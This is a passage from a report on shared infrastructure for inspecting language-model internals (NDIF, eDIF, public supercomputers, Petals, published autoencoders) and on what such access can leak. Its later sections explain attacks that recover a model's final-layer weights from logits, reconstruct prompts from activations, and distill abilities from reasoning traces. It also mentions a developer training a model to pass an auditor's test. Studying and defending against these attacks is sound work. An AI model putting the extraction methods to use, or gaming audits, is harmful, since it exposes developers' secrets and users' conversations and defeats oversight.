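*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the same software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, much less than NDIF's H200 server, and ran requests in the order they arrived. Sixteen researchers in seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants, used it between May and June 2025.

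The server mainly hosted three models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, used one GPU. The other two were Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1. The one with 8 billion weights used two GPUs, and the one with 70 billion used five. At two bytes per weight, the three models' weights fill about 157 GB of the server's 384 GB of GPU memory. Some of the rest was needed as working memory, but much of it was probably wasted because the software couldn't place two models on the same GPU. For example, GPT-2 small occupied a 48 GB GPU, although its weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte.

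Use rose from a few requests a day to more than 700 on the busiest day, and most requests succeeded. But models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Users wanted to combine several steps in one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. They would then have to download only the final result. They also wanted built-in support for training sparse autoencoders remotely.

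Heithoff and colleagues report that about half the users estimated time savings of 10% to 30%, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. This is weak evidence because few participants gave feedback (the percentages are consistent with six people), there was no comparison group, and Heithoff and colleagues built and ran the service themselves.

The participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and only occasionally the larger one. This may be partly because the pilot was short, since people tend to try an experiment on a small model first. A researcher could run either of the two smaller models on a single good GPU, so although the pilot shows that a small university can run the software and that people like using it, it provides less evidence of demand for inspecting models that outsiders can't run themselves.

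### Several sites instead of one

A second site with the same interface as NDIF lets researchers run their experiments with few changes if NDIF turns them away or loses its funding. The idea goes back to *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by one of NDIF's founders, who envisions a "fabric" of several providers, including neutral ones that don't compete with their users.

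If researchers suspect that a host has altered a model or returned faulty activations, they can also run the same test at a second site. The comparison works only if both sites use the same weights at the same precision.

NDIF and eDIF are compatible but still separate services. They have separate accounts, and a model on one may not be available on the other. Most of NDIF's computers are reserved for people with US ties, and the eDIF pilot admitted only researchers in Europe, so a researcher in Kenya without a US collaborator would not have had access to either.

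eDIF's experience also shows how hard it is to add sites. Heithoff and colleagues moved part of the system to a computing cluster at another German university, with eight AMD GPUs of 192 GB each. Switching from Nvidia to AMD was fairly easy because PyTorch hides most of the differences. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. It gives users machines for a fixed time, but a shared service has to be available whenever a request arrives. It also doesn't allow Docker, the packaging software that NDIF relies on, because Docker needs administrator rights. The team had to rewrite much of the set-up, and the resulting copy ran without a connection to the main server.

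For several sites to work as one service, each would have to accept the others' accounts and publish exactly which model files it runs. Someone would have to decide how to route requests and who pays when one site's users fill another's queue. The sites would also need common rules on what they log and how long they keep it. Heithoff and colleagues plan access tokens, user roles, quotas and compliance with European data-protection law, which would meet some of these needs.

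Adding sites reduces dependence on any one host, but all the sites still share some dependencies. Both services run software from the same team at Northeastern, so a bug in it could produce the same wrong result on both, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. Both also get their models from Hugging Face, and NDIF relies on it to check permission, since users must download the model's map from there before sending a request. If one agency funded every site, they would all depend on that agency too.

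### Open-weight models as stand-ins

All these services host models that anyone can already download. A researcher who uses them to learn about a closed model has to study an open one instead and hope that it is similar enough.

The models that interpretability researchers study have fallen further behind open-weight releases in size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and compared the largest model in each with the models released with open weights. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model in these papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. They left out papers that studied only closed or custom models, so the figures don't cover most of the work that developers do on their own systems.

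The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Closed models led on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, in the 2024 comparison, and the strongest models are still closed in late 2026. The listed NDIF models are even further behind, since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, both more than a year before Claude Mythos Preview. NDIF could partly close this gap by hosting a newer open-weight model such as GLM-5, which would fit on its H200 server at one byte per weight. NDIF keeps its current list on a separate status page and may have added newer models.

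Open-weight models may be useful stand-ins for closed ones because language models from different companies have broadly similar designs and training, so a method that works on one has a fair chance of working on another. Researchers have used probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles on both open-weight models and Claude. Some specific findings also carry over. The clearest example is that attacks researchers built on open-weight models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, although this shows similar weaknesses rather than similar internals.

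Details are less likely to carry over. A probe trained on one model can't be applied to a model with a different width, and two models of the same width arrange information differently unless one was derived from the other. In the studies of deception described earlier, results varied a good deal even among open-weight models, and a closed model could differ from them more.

Training one model to imitate another's text doesn't solve this. The Llama models in the eDIF pilot were trained on R1's answers, but their layers are still Llama's, so a finding about their activations may not be true of R1. The same problem limits the probe that used GLM's activations to analyze Gemini's transcripts.

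It seems reasonable to use open-weight models to develop inspection methods and measure how often those methods raise false alarms. But an auditor who has to say whether a particular closed model conceals something still needs access to that model. If a probe works on five open-weight models, it is more plausible that one trained on the closed model would work too, but the auditor can't tell from those results what it would find.

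Researchers could measure how well findings transfer by identifying a pattern in models from several developers, predicting where it should appear in a model they haven't examined, and recording how often they are right. Shared services are well suited to this because one site can host all the models. Heithoff and colleagues plan to compare DeepSeek and Qwen. Testing whether findings transfer from open-weight to closed models would still require a developer willing to check the predictions.

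### The same interface for a closed model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies can technically offer the interface while keeping their weights secret, and encourage companies to do so. Garçon partly supports this claim, since Anthropic's own staff used it to inspect the company's models remotely years ago. Opening such a system to outsiders is harder because they could use it to try to copy the model.

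Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that fill 2 TB, and all users together may download 10 GB a day. Copying the weights would take at least 200 days, and such steady traffic would be easy to notice. Honest users would lose little if their experiments return scores instead of activations. The limit doesn't stop someone from learning trade secrets from a small amount of well-chosen data, which later sections discuss.

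NNsight's map of the model would also be a problem for a developer because it shows the number of layers, their widths and how they connect, which companies often keep secret. A developer could instead offer a simplified map with neutral names and only some of the layers. Researchers could still train probes and steer the model at those layers, but they couldn't trace a computation through the missing parts.

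Whoever runs the server can also see the research, because an intervention graph contains the whole method, including the prompts, the layers, the vectors and the results the researcher requested. Using a university's server may therefore expose an idea before publication. If the developer under audit runs the server, it could see which behaviour the auditor suspects and train the model to pass that test before the auditor has finished.

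Bau saw a version of this problem in business, where companies that build products on a large model don't want to show their training data to its developer, who may compete with them. His solution is a neutral host, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust that host with the weights, and most developers have been unwilling to.

An auditor can hide part of their method from the developer by downloading activations and analysing them on their own computers. The developer then sees the prompts and which layers the auditor chose, but not the probe. However, this leaves the developer's secrets less protected, because far more data leaves its servers. It also doesn't work for steering, because the auditor has to send the steering vector to the model. A contract could forbid the developer's staff from reading the requests, but the auditor couldn't check that they complied. Secure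 enclaves might let the server run requests that its operator can't read.

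## Public computers, volunteer networks and published interpretability tools

If neither NDIF nor eDIF hosts an open-weight model, researchers have other ways to share the cost of inspecting it. Governments grant time on public supercomputers, volunteers can each run a few layers of a model on their own GPUs, and some companies publish interpretability tools they have already paid to train.

### The US programme

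The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers access to computers, software and model credits from government agencies, universities and companies. It also supports NDIF. NSF started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, and Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The money is mainly for coordination, a web portal and user support rather than new GPUs. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, NAIRR still has no permanent status, although senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law.

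*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the machines that the federal government supports. They contain 1,360 H100-generation GPUs and about 900 older A100s, but NAIRR users share them with others. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial resources were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Most of these resources were not available all year, and many were already nearly fully used for other work.

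To get time on these machines, a researcher submits a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. The programme lists interpretability among its research areas. Applicants hear back within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks, so someone who wants to inspect a newly released model could wait almost four months. A smaller start-up award covers one machine for up to three months and takes two weeks to review, so it is probably the better route for a first probing or steering experiment.

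NAIRR requires users to work through an organisation based in the US and to make their research products openly available. The openness rule suits academics, but it could be awkward for an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and wants to give the developer time to fix it.

A committee matches successful proposals to machines, and every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it. The suppliers include OpenAI and Microsoft, both of which have released open-weight models. So a company might learn, before the work begins, that someone plans to inspect its model. Applicants who need only government-funded machines can avoid this by asking to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners.

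Part of NAIRR runs on machines lent by the large firms that dominate private compute. NSF lists pledges of $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud and $24 million of computing on Nvidia's. According to Microsoft, one type of its machines on offer has 188 GB of GPU memory, which is enough to load Llama-3.1-70B at two bytes per weight. NSF also announced that Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, promised one million H100-hours. That equals 114 H100s running for a year, or about 22 times the estimated compute for the first Gemma Scope.

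Companies can also stop lending computing power. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed the Amazon, Google and Nvidia clouds as "on pause" in September 2025, and slides by Dahan and colleagues still listed them that way four months later. The university machines stayed on the list throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic contribute credits for using their models, but these don't help researchers inspect the models' internals.

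### The UK programme

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is more concentrated. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is four times as many GPUs of this generation as NAIRR's federally supported machines have combined. But Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

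The programme's other site is the University of Cambridge. Its earlier machine, Dawn, had 1,024 Intel GPUs, but the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a newer one, Zenith. The university says each Zenith server has eight AMD GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each, or about 2,470 GB in total. One server could hold the two-byte weights of GLM-5 and leave almost 1,000 GB for activations, so a research group would avoid the difficult job of tracking activations across several servers.

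The largest recent round of applications, for the UK government's *AI open access call*, closed in July 2026. The call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Even the minimum is slightly more than the estimated 45,000 H100-hours used for the first Gemma Scope, so a university group with an award could attempt a suite of autoencoders that size. First-time users can instead apply at any time for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to train hundreds of autoencoders at 12 hours each.

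Each applicant to the open call reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals, and proposals that scored well enough entered a partial lottery. The lottery makes it harder for a few reviewers to shut out a topic they dislike. But the government had already chosen the priority areas, which included fusion, medicine and quantum technology. A study of a language model's internals would have had to qualify as "AI for scientific discovery", a category that includes new algorithms and software tools. Officials also made the final decisions, and they can pause any project when the country urgently needs the machine.

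Researchers can also get access to Isambard-AI in other ways. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of alignment training, acknowledges the UK AI Security Institute for access and calls its support essential. Research for *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), on models that process video and text, also used the machine. NDIF is still the clearest documented case of a public programme supporting work on the internals of large language models.

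The UK government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, partly by renting cloud computers. *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, from the technology ministry (DSIT), describes a plan to hire one supplier to connect cloud services to AIRR. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists the contract at up to £250 million over a maximum of four years. The government's *Cloud access call* has also offered small companies up to £400,000 per project in credits with approved cloud providers. Some of the new public capacity may therefore sit in the data centres of the same large firms. A paid contract is harder to pause than a donation, but the government still wouldn't own the computers.

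### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Factories are centres that help researchers and companies use the supercomputers of EuroHPC, which the EU and European governments fund jointly. EuroHPC had selected 19 centres by October 2025. Its machines include JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 chips, and Leonardo in Italy, with nearly 14,000 GPUs based on the A100. EuroHPC awards computing time through calls that range from small, quick awards to large, peer-reviewed ones, and national bodies allocate their own shares of the time.

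At least one interpretability project has used Leonardo. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders for a model trained on particle-physics data. The researchers got their computing time through a grant from Italy's nuclear physics institute, not through an AI Factory. The model is very different from a commercial chatbot, but the same method can be used on both.

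A California law passed in 2025 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computer, and report by January 2027. CalCompute will have no capacity to allocate until the state funds and builds it.

### How a volunteer network runs a model

Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) was designed to run very large models without a supercomputer. Each volunteer's computer, called a server, holds a few consecutive layers of the model. The paper used BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, so it would need 44 GPUs with 8 GB each. Rounding each weight to one byte reduces the number of GPUs to 22.

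Suppose a researcher asks the network to continue "The capital of France is". Her computer stores the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. It looks up the five or so tokens and sends their lists to the server with the first layers. That server runs its layers, and the resulting activations become the input for the next server. The last server returns its activations to the researcher's computer, which calculates the logits and picks "Paris". The activations for "Paris" then have to pass through every server before the model can produce another token.

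Volunteers may switch off their machines at any time. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which the researcher's computer keeps a copy of everything each server receives. If a server disconnects, a replacement with the same layers can use that copy to rebuild the lost KV cache. If all the servers with certain layers leave, others can switch to those layers.

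### Why delay slows generation

The activations for one token are small, about 24 KB for a model of this size. Let n be the number of servers, d the delay for a message to get from one machine to the next, s the size of one token's activations and B the speed of the connection. With n servers there are n + 1 transfers, including the first from the researcher and the last back to her. Ignoring the time the GPUs spend computing, generating t tokens takes

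t × (n + 1) × (d + s/B)

If the text already exists, the servers can process all its tokens together, and the time is only

(n + 1) × (d + t × s/B)

With 22 servers, a delay of 50 milliseconds and a connection of 100 megabits per second (so s/B is about 2 milliseconds), generating 200 tokens takes about 239 seconds, while processing 200 existing tokens takes about 10. Both jobs move the same amount of data, but generation repeats the delay for each token. A faster connection would shorten generation by at most 9 seconds.

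The tests by Borzunov and colleagues fit this account. On 12 simulated servers, cutting the connection speed from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second left short-text generation at 1.24 tokens per second. Then raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds reduced generation to 0.57 tokens per second. On 14 real servers in Europe and North America, they got 0.83 tokens per second, or about four minutes for a 200-token reply. That was still more than four times as fast as the best speed they calculated for one A100 that kept loading BLOOM's layers from ordinary memory.

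### What a researcher can do on a volunteer network

Unlike most commercial APIs, Petals lets the user see activations. She can train a probe on them, or change them before they go on to the next layers to steer the model or patch between layers. The servers also return gradients, so she can fine-tune the model with small added tables of numbers or search for prompts that make it fail. The added tables stay on her computer and the servers never change their weights, so several people can train on the same network at once. But intermediate values within a layer stay on the volunteer's machine, so she can't do finer patching unless the volunteer changes the software.

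The real network processed existing text at 179 tokens per second in batches of 64 texts. At that speed, collecting data for sparse autoencoders from a billion tokens would take more than two months, compared with hours on a modern server.

Newer projects such as exo and Gradient's Parallax also split a model between ordinary machines. Exo connects devices that a person or group already owns. Both projects were built mainly for generating text, so a researcher would probably have to add inspection tools. Shared services such as NDIF are the closer successor for interpretability, because they keep the model's parts close together and run the experiment beside them.

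### Catching a false result

A volunteer could return wrong activations, through a fault or on purpose. The 2023 version of Petals offers little protection against this. Its servers can compare checksums, short codes calculated from the data, to confirm that the researcher and the next server received the same activations. But if a server sends the same false values to both, the checksums still match.

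Since the weights are public, the researcher can do better by downloading a layer and repeating its computation. One layer of Llama-3.1-70B takes up less than 2 GB at two bytes per weight, so a modest GPU is enough. She doesn't need to repeat everything. If a server falsifies a fraction f of its results and doesn't know which ones she will check, the chance of catching it in k random checks is

1 − (1 − f)^k

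A researcher who checks 100 of a server's results has a 99.4% chance of catching it if it falsifies 5% of them, but only a 63% chance if it falsifies 1%. She can also send the same input to two servers and compare the results, but that fails if one person runs both.

Results from honest volunteers don't match exactly, because different GPUs round numbers differently and some servers may store each weight in one byte. The researcher has to accept small differences, and a dishonest volunteer could exploit this by adding a vector that stays within the accepted range but shifts a probe's score. It would be sensible to repeat the key runs on a trusted machine before publishing a surprising result.

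### Why closed weights can't go to volunteers

Volunteers can copy the weights of the layers they run, because those weights must be in usable form on GPUs the volunteers control. In the BLOOM example, the whole model could leak if 22 volunteers combined their copies, or if one person joined 22 times and collected every part.

Encrypting the weights in transit doesn't hide them from volunteers, because an ordinary GPU has to decrypt them before using them. A developer could restrict the network to machines it trusts, but then it would be choosing the hosts and the network would no longer consist of volunteers. Secure enclaves might hide the weights from a machine's owner, but few volunteers have suitable hardware.

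### Autoencoders that anyone can download

Volunteers split the work of running a model, whereas published tools let many groups reuse computation that one group has already done. If training a set of autoencoders takes C GPU-hours and k groups use it, each group's share is C / k, plus the compute for its own experiments. If 100 groups use the first Gemma Scope, each one's share of the training is about 450 H100-hours. The groups don't have to supply this compute, because Google has already done the training.

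*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) shows how published tools save researchers from training their own. The researchers downloaded Gemma Scope autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that influence words the model has yet to write. The project used 250 GPU-hours on a machine with four A40s, which a university can manage. About 240 of those hours were spent steering groups of features.

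Gemma Scope 2 extends the approach to larger models, with perhaps more than 2,200 autoencoders. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope applies it to Qwen models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also cites Llama Scope, which found millions of features in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Circuit tracing and Neuronpedia

Autoencoders show which features are active but not how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing tries to show this with transcoders, related networks that imitate part of the model's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes two types, both of which imitate the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A per-layer transcoder takes the input to one layer's MLP and predicts its output. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts what its features contribute to the MLPs of later layers.

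Once the transcoders stand in for the MLPs, software can estimate the direct contribution of feature a to a later feature or logit b as

f_a × ∂b/∂f_a

where f_a is how active feature a is, and the gradient treats the model's attention pattern as fixed. In an invented example, if a Texas feature has a value of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit of "Austin", its contribution is 1.5. The software calculates many such contributions, drops the small ones and draws the rest as a graph. The transcoders imitate the model imperfectly, so the researcher should then test the important features in the original model.

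Hanna and colleagues released transcoders for Qwen3 models in 2025, along with open code for tracing circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used these transcoders, which have 163,840 features each. They are free to download, but a complete set for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, would have about 48 billion weights, six times as many as the model. Software can load one layer at a time, but the size will still affect a researcher with a single GPU.

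Neuronpedia, a public website, lets visitors investigate simple questions about model internals without a GPU. It displays features from many published suites, with labels and the texts that activate them most, and lets visitors steer some models and draw circuit graphs in a browser. Visitors can work only with the models and tools on the site. For anything larger, researchers can download the published files and run experiments themselves.

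### The publisher's choices

Whoever trains a suite decides which models and layers it covers and what text it is trained on. The planning study, for example, used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A researcher studying how the chatbot refuses requests would have to check that the same features still worked or train new ones. If the training text contains few lies, the suite may have no clear feature for lying, however many features it has.

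This matters more when the publisher is also the model's developer, as Google is for Gemma and Alibaba is for Qwen. Even if the developer hides nothing, outsiders can end up studying its models mainly through features it chose to make available. An outsider can check part of a suite for gaps by training one autoencoder of the 12-hour kind on different text, for about $62 in GPU rent, and looking for important features that the suite lacks. Publishers can make such checks easier by releasing their training code, as the neutrino researchers did. Those researchers also archived their model and several of their autoencoders.

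A developer could also publish autoencoders for a closed model, but they would be of little use on their own. An autoencoder needs the model's activations as input, and outsiders can't get these unless the developer supplies them.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the options for open-weight models. The largest model listed for public computers is one that fits on a single Zenith server at two bytes per weight. The largest listed for volunteer networks is the largest that Borzunov and colleagues tested, though Petals later supported models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

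| | Public computers | Volunteer networks | Published tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | usually no fee for academics, but an application and a wait | no fee, but slow generation and time spent checking results | free download, plus GPU time for new experiments |
| Largest practical model | about 744 billion weights on one server | 176 billion weights in published tests | 27 billion weights in Gemma Scope 2 |
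| Supported methods | all, including direct study of the weights | probes, steering, patching between layers, gradients and small fine-tuning jobs | finding and steering features, and circuit tracing where transcoders exist |
| Who can withdraw it | the government, the computing centre or a company that lends machines | the volunteers | nobody, once the user has a copy; a website's operator can close it |

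For most university groups, the best plan is probably to download a published suite and apply for public computing time to run it. Volunteer networks are a fallback for those who can't get time on a public machine, including many researchers outside the US, the UK and the EU.

Public computers are the most capable option but also the easiest to lose, since a change in government priorities can end a project halfway through. Researchers who keep their own copies of the weights, autoencoders and code can continue on rented GPUs if they lose their allocation.

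## What access to internals can leak

The developer of an open-weight model has already released the weights, so it loses little when outsiders inspect a copy. Inspecting a closed model could leak its weights, as well as the developer's training methods, its users' conversations or the weak points of its safeguards. An outsider might have to copy hundreds of gigabytes to take the weights, but could reveal some of the other information in a sentence.

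### What a developer has to protect

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies usually give two reasons for such secrecy, competition and safety. Trade secrets are valuable because competitors don't have them, while information that poses a security risk would help someone cause harm if disclosed, often to people outside the company. Several of the things a developer protects are both trade secrets and security risks.

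| What could leak | Trade secret? | Security risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes, a competitor could sell the model's abilities | yes, a criminal could run the model without safeguards |
| Architecture, such as the number of layers and their width | yes | slight, since more information makes attacks easier to build |
| Training methods | yes | indirect, since a hostile state could build a similar model |
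| Training data | yes | sometimes, if it contains private or hazardous material |
| Users' data | seldom | yes, mainly to the users' privacy |
| Unreleased abilities | yes, they reveal product plans | yes, if the abilities are dangerous |
| How the safeguards work | slight | yes, attackers could look for ways around them |

Who benefits from a leak depends on what is leaked. A model's width could help a rival estimate its size and running costs but would be of little use to a criminal, while a list of prompts that get past the safeguards would be far more useful to a criminal than to a rival.

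### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), describes seven categories of risk, plus weaponisation, which it treats as a possible outcome of the others. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each of seven kinds of access contributes to each risk. The table shows three of them, with a dash for "not applicable".

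| Risk | What happens | Sending queries | Reading internals | Writing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs | medium | high | medium |
| Capability reconstruction | someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | low | medium | – |
| Model manipulation | someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor | – | – | high |
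| Jailbreak or safety bypass | someone gets around the safeguards | high | medium | high |
| Accidental exposure | sensitive information gets out by mistake | low | high | medium |
| Credential compromise | an attacker obtains an evaluator's login | medium | medium | medium |
| Access persistence | access continues after it should have ended | medium | – | high |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | someone uses the model to cause harm | medium | medium | high |

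A high rating means the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts, whom they consulted individually or in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

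Google supported the project, and people from AI developers, which might welcome a long list of dangers, took part in the workshops. RUSI doesn't argue for keeping outsiders away, however, and the first recommendation on its summary page is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

The matrix's categories are too broad to show what an inspection service can safely offer. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights. Its theft rating is high because someone with access to the weights can copy them directly, which a researcher who only receives activations from a server can't do. "Writing internals" covers both steering, which NDIF's software undoes after each run, and permanent changes to the weights, which could leave a backdoor that affects later users. Most inspection methods need only activations and temporary changes, but the matrix has no separate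 ratings for these.

The dash for access persistence under "reading internals" is also hard to explain. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium for queries because someone with long-term access can gradually collect information. Someone with long-term access to activations can do the same.

Few of their examples come from evaluations. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak shows that handing out copies is risky, but it is weak evidence against a service that keeps the weights on its own machines. In another example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee, who had access through his job rather than an evaluation, with stealing information about the data centres where the company trains its AI models.

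### How outputs reveal a model's structure

Someone who never sees the weights can still work out some of them from the numbers a model returns. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations h by a table of weights W to produce the logits z:

z = W h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation, so it has d columns, where d is the model's width. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the original LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

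Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Every list of logits is a multiple of the first column plus a multiple of the second. Final activations of (1, 2) give the logits (1, 2, 4, −1), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 7, 2). Any other list is a combination of these two, such as their sum, (4, 3, 11, 1). An outsider who never finds a third independent list can conclude that the width is 2.

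In general, let the columns of Q be the logits from many prompts, and the columns of H the matching final activations. Then Q = WH, and

rank(Q) ≤ d

where the rank is the number of independent lists. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals d. Q then also reveals W itself, except for a change of coordinates that no output can show.

Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last table of two small GPT-3 models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000. As agreed with OpenAI, they didn't publish that width, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

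Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their attack. The attack relied on a setting that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and both companies limited how users could combine that setting with token probabilities. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers write that these limits make the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so its models weren't vulnerable to the attack.

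In a large model like Llama-3.1-70B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, the last table contains about a billion weights, or roughly 1.4% of the total. The method can't go deeper because the layers below aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) used toy models to show that very different weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, 87.5% of the parameters in a table could vary without affecting any output, so no number of queries could have revealed them. The parameters of a real model may be less free to vary.

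Access to internals removes part of this protection. If a step in the model is linear, someone with enough pairs of its inputs and outputs can calculate its weights, much as two points determine a line. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes how someone could compute the weights of linear layers from intermediate activations, even if a security protocol has shuffled the order of the activations. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that the feed-forward part of a layer, which is non-linear and processes each token separately, can also leak its structure if an outsider can choose its inputs and see its raw outputs.

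An interface that let researchers read and write values anywhere in the model would come close to allowing this. One that returned activations from a single late layer would reveal much less, and one that returned only a probe's score would reveal even less.

Finlayson and colleagues see a benefit in the leak they found. The set of logits a model can produce works like a signature, so outsiders can use it to check which model an API is serving and whether the developer has changed it without saying so. This is useful to auditors because their findings about one version may not apply to the next.

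### How activations and gradients reveal text

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the design behind most language models, turn different prompts into different activations. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations.

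*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who follows the rules but secretly stores the activations she is allowed to see. The researchers recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation from the activations at a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing tokens.

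That attack used the model's weights, which an outsider inspecting a closed model wouldn't have. But Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate activations back into text, and it scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. To train such a model, an auditor only has to run her own texts through the inspected model and see the activations, which many inspection services would allow. The attack works less well if her texts differ in kind from the users'. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including added noise, and none stopped this attack without making the inspected model much less useful.

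*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating last-layer activations and the original text as equally sensitive. Most inspections can easily follow this sensible rule, because the activations contain nothing private if auditors write their own prompts or use public texts. The rule is harder to follow when an audit needs real conversations, for example to measure how often a model misleads its users. The developer could then run the probe itself and return only the scores.

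Weight gradients computed on private training examples can also leak text. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined as many as 128 examples. However, *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains that such attacks assume full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. The attacks are therefore mainly a danger to groups that train a model together without sharing their data.

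An auditor who computes gradients for her own prompts learns nothing about users, although she may learn something about the weights. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients were enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. They write that methods from that line of research don't scale to commercial language models, partly because those models are far larger and more complicated.

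### Copying abilities without the weights

A competitor may not need a closed model's weights if it can train its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation was that DeepSeek had abused the ordinary API, not that it had improper access.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that someone can partly imitate a model using only its final answers, but that copying works substantially better with the model's reasoning as well. This gives developers a commercial reason to hide the chain of thought, even from auditors.

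Hiding a model's full reasoning may protect less than developers hope. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers took the reasoning summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini show to users and had another model expand them into approximate reasoning. They trained small models on the expanded text, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. These models did about as well as ones that had learned from the full reasoning. But they had at most 3 billion weights, and the researchers didn't try to copy the developers' most capable models, so the finding may not hold for larger systems.

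The risk of distillation comes mainly from letting people use a model, and paying customers already pose it. An inspection increases the risk if the auditor can take away raw reasoning or full token probabilities in bulk. Taking a few thousand transcripts to train a probe adds little to the risk.

### What a daily output limit protects

Bau's idea of limiting how much data can leave a service works well against bulk copying. Take a model with 744 billion weights, the size of GLM-5, stored at one byte per weight. If all users together may take out 1 GB a day, copying the weights takes

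744 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 744 days

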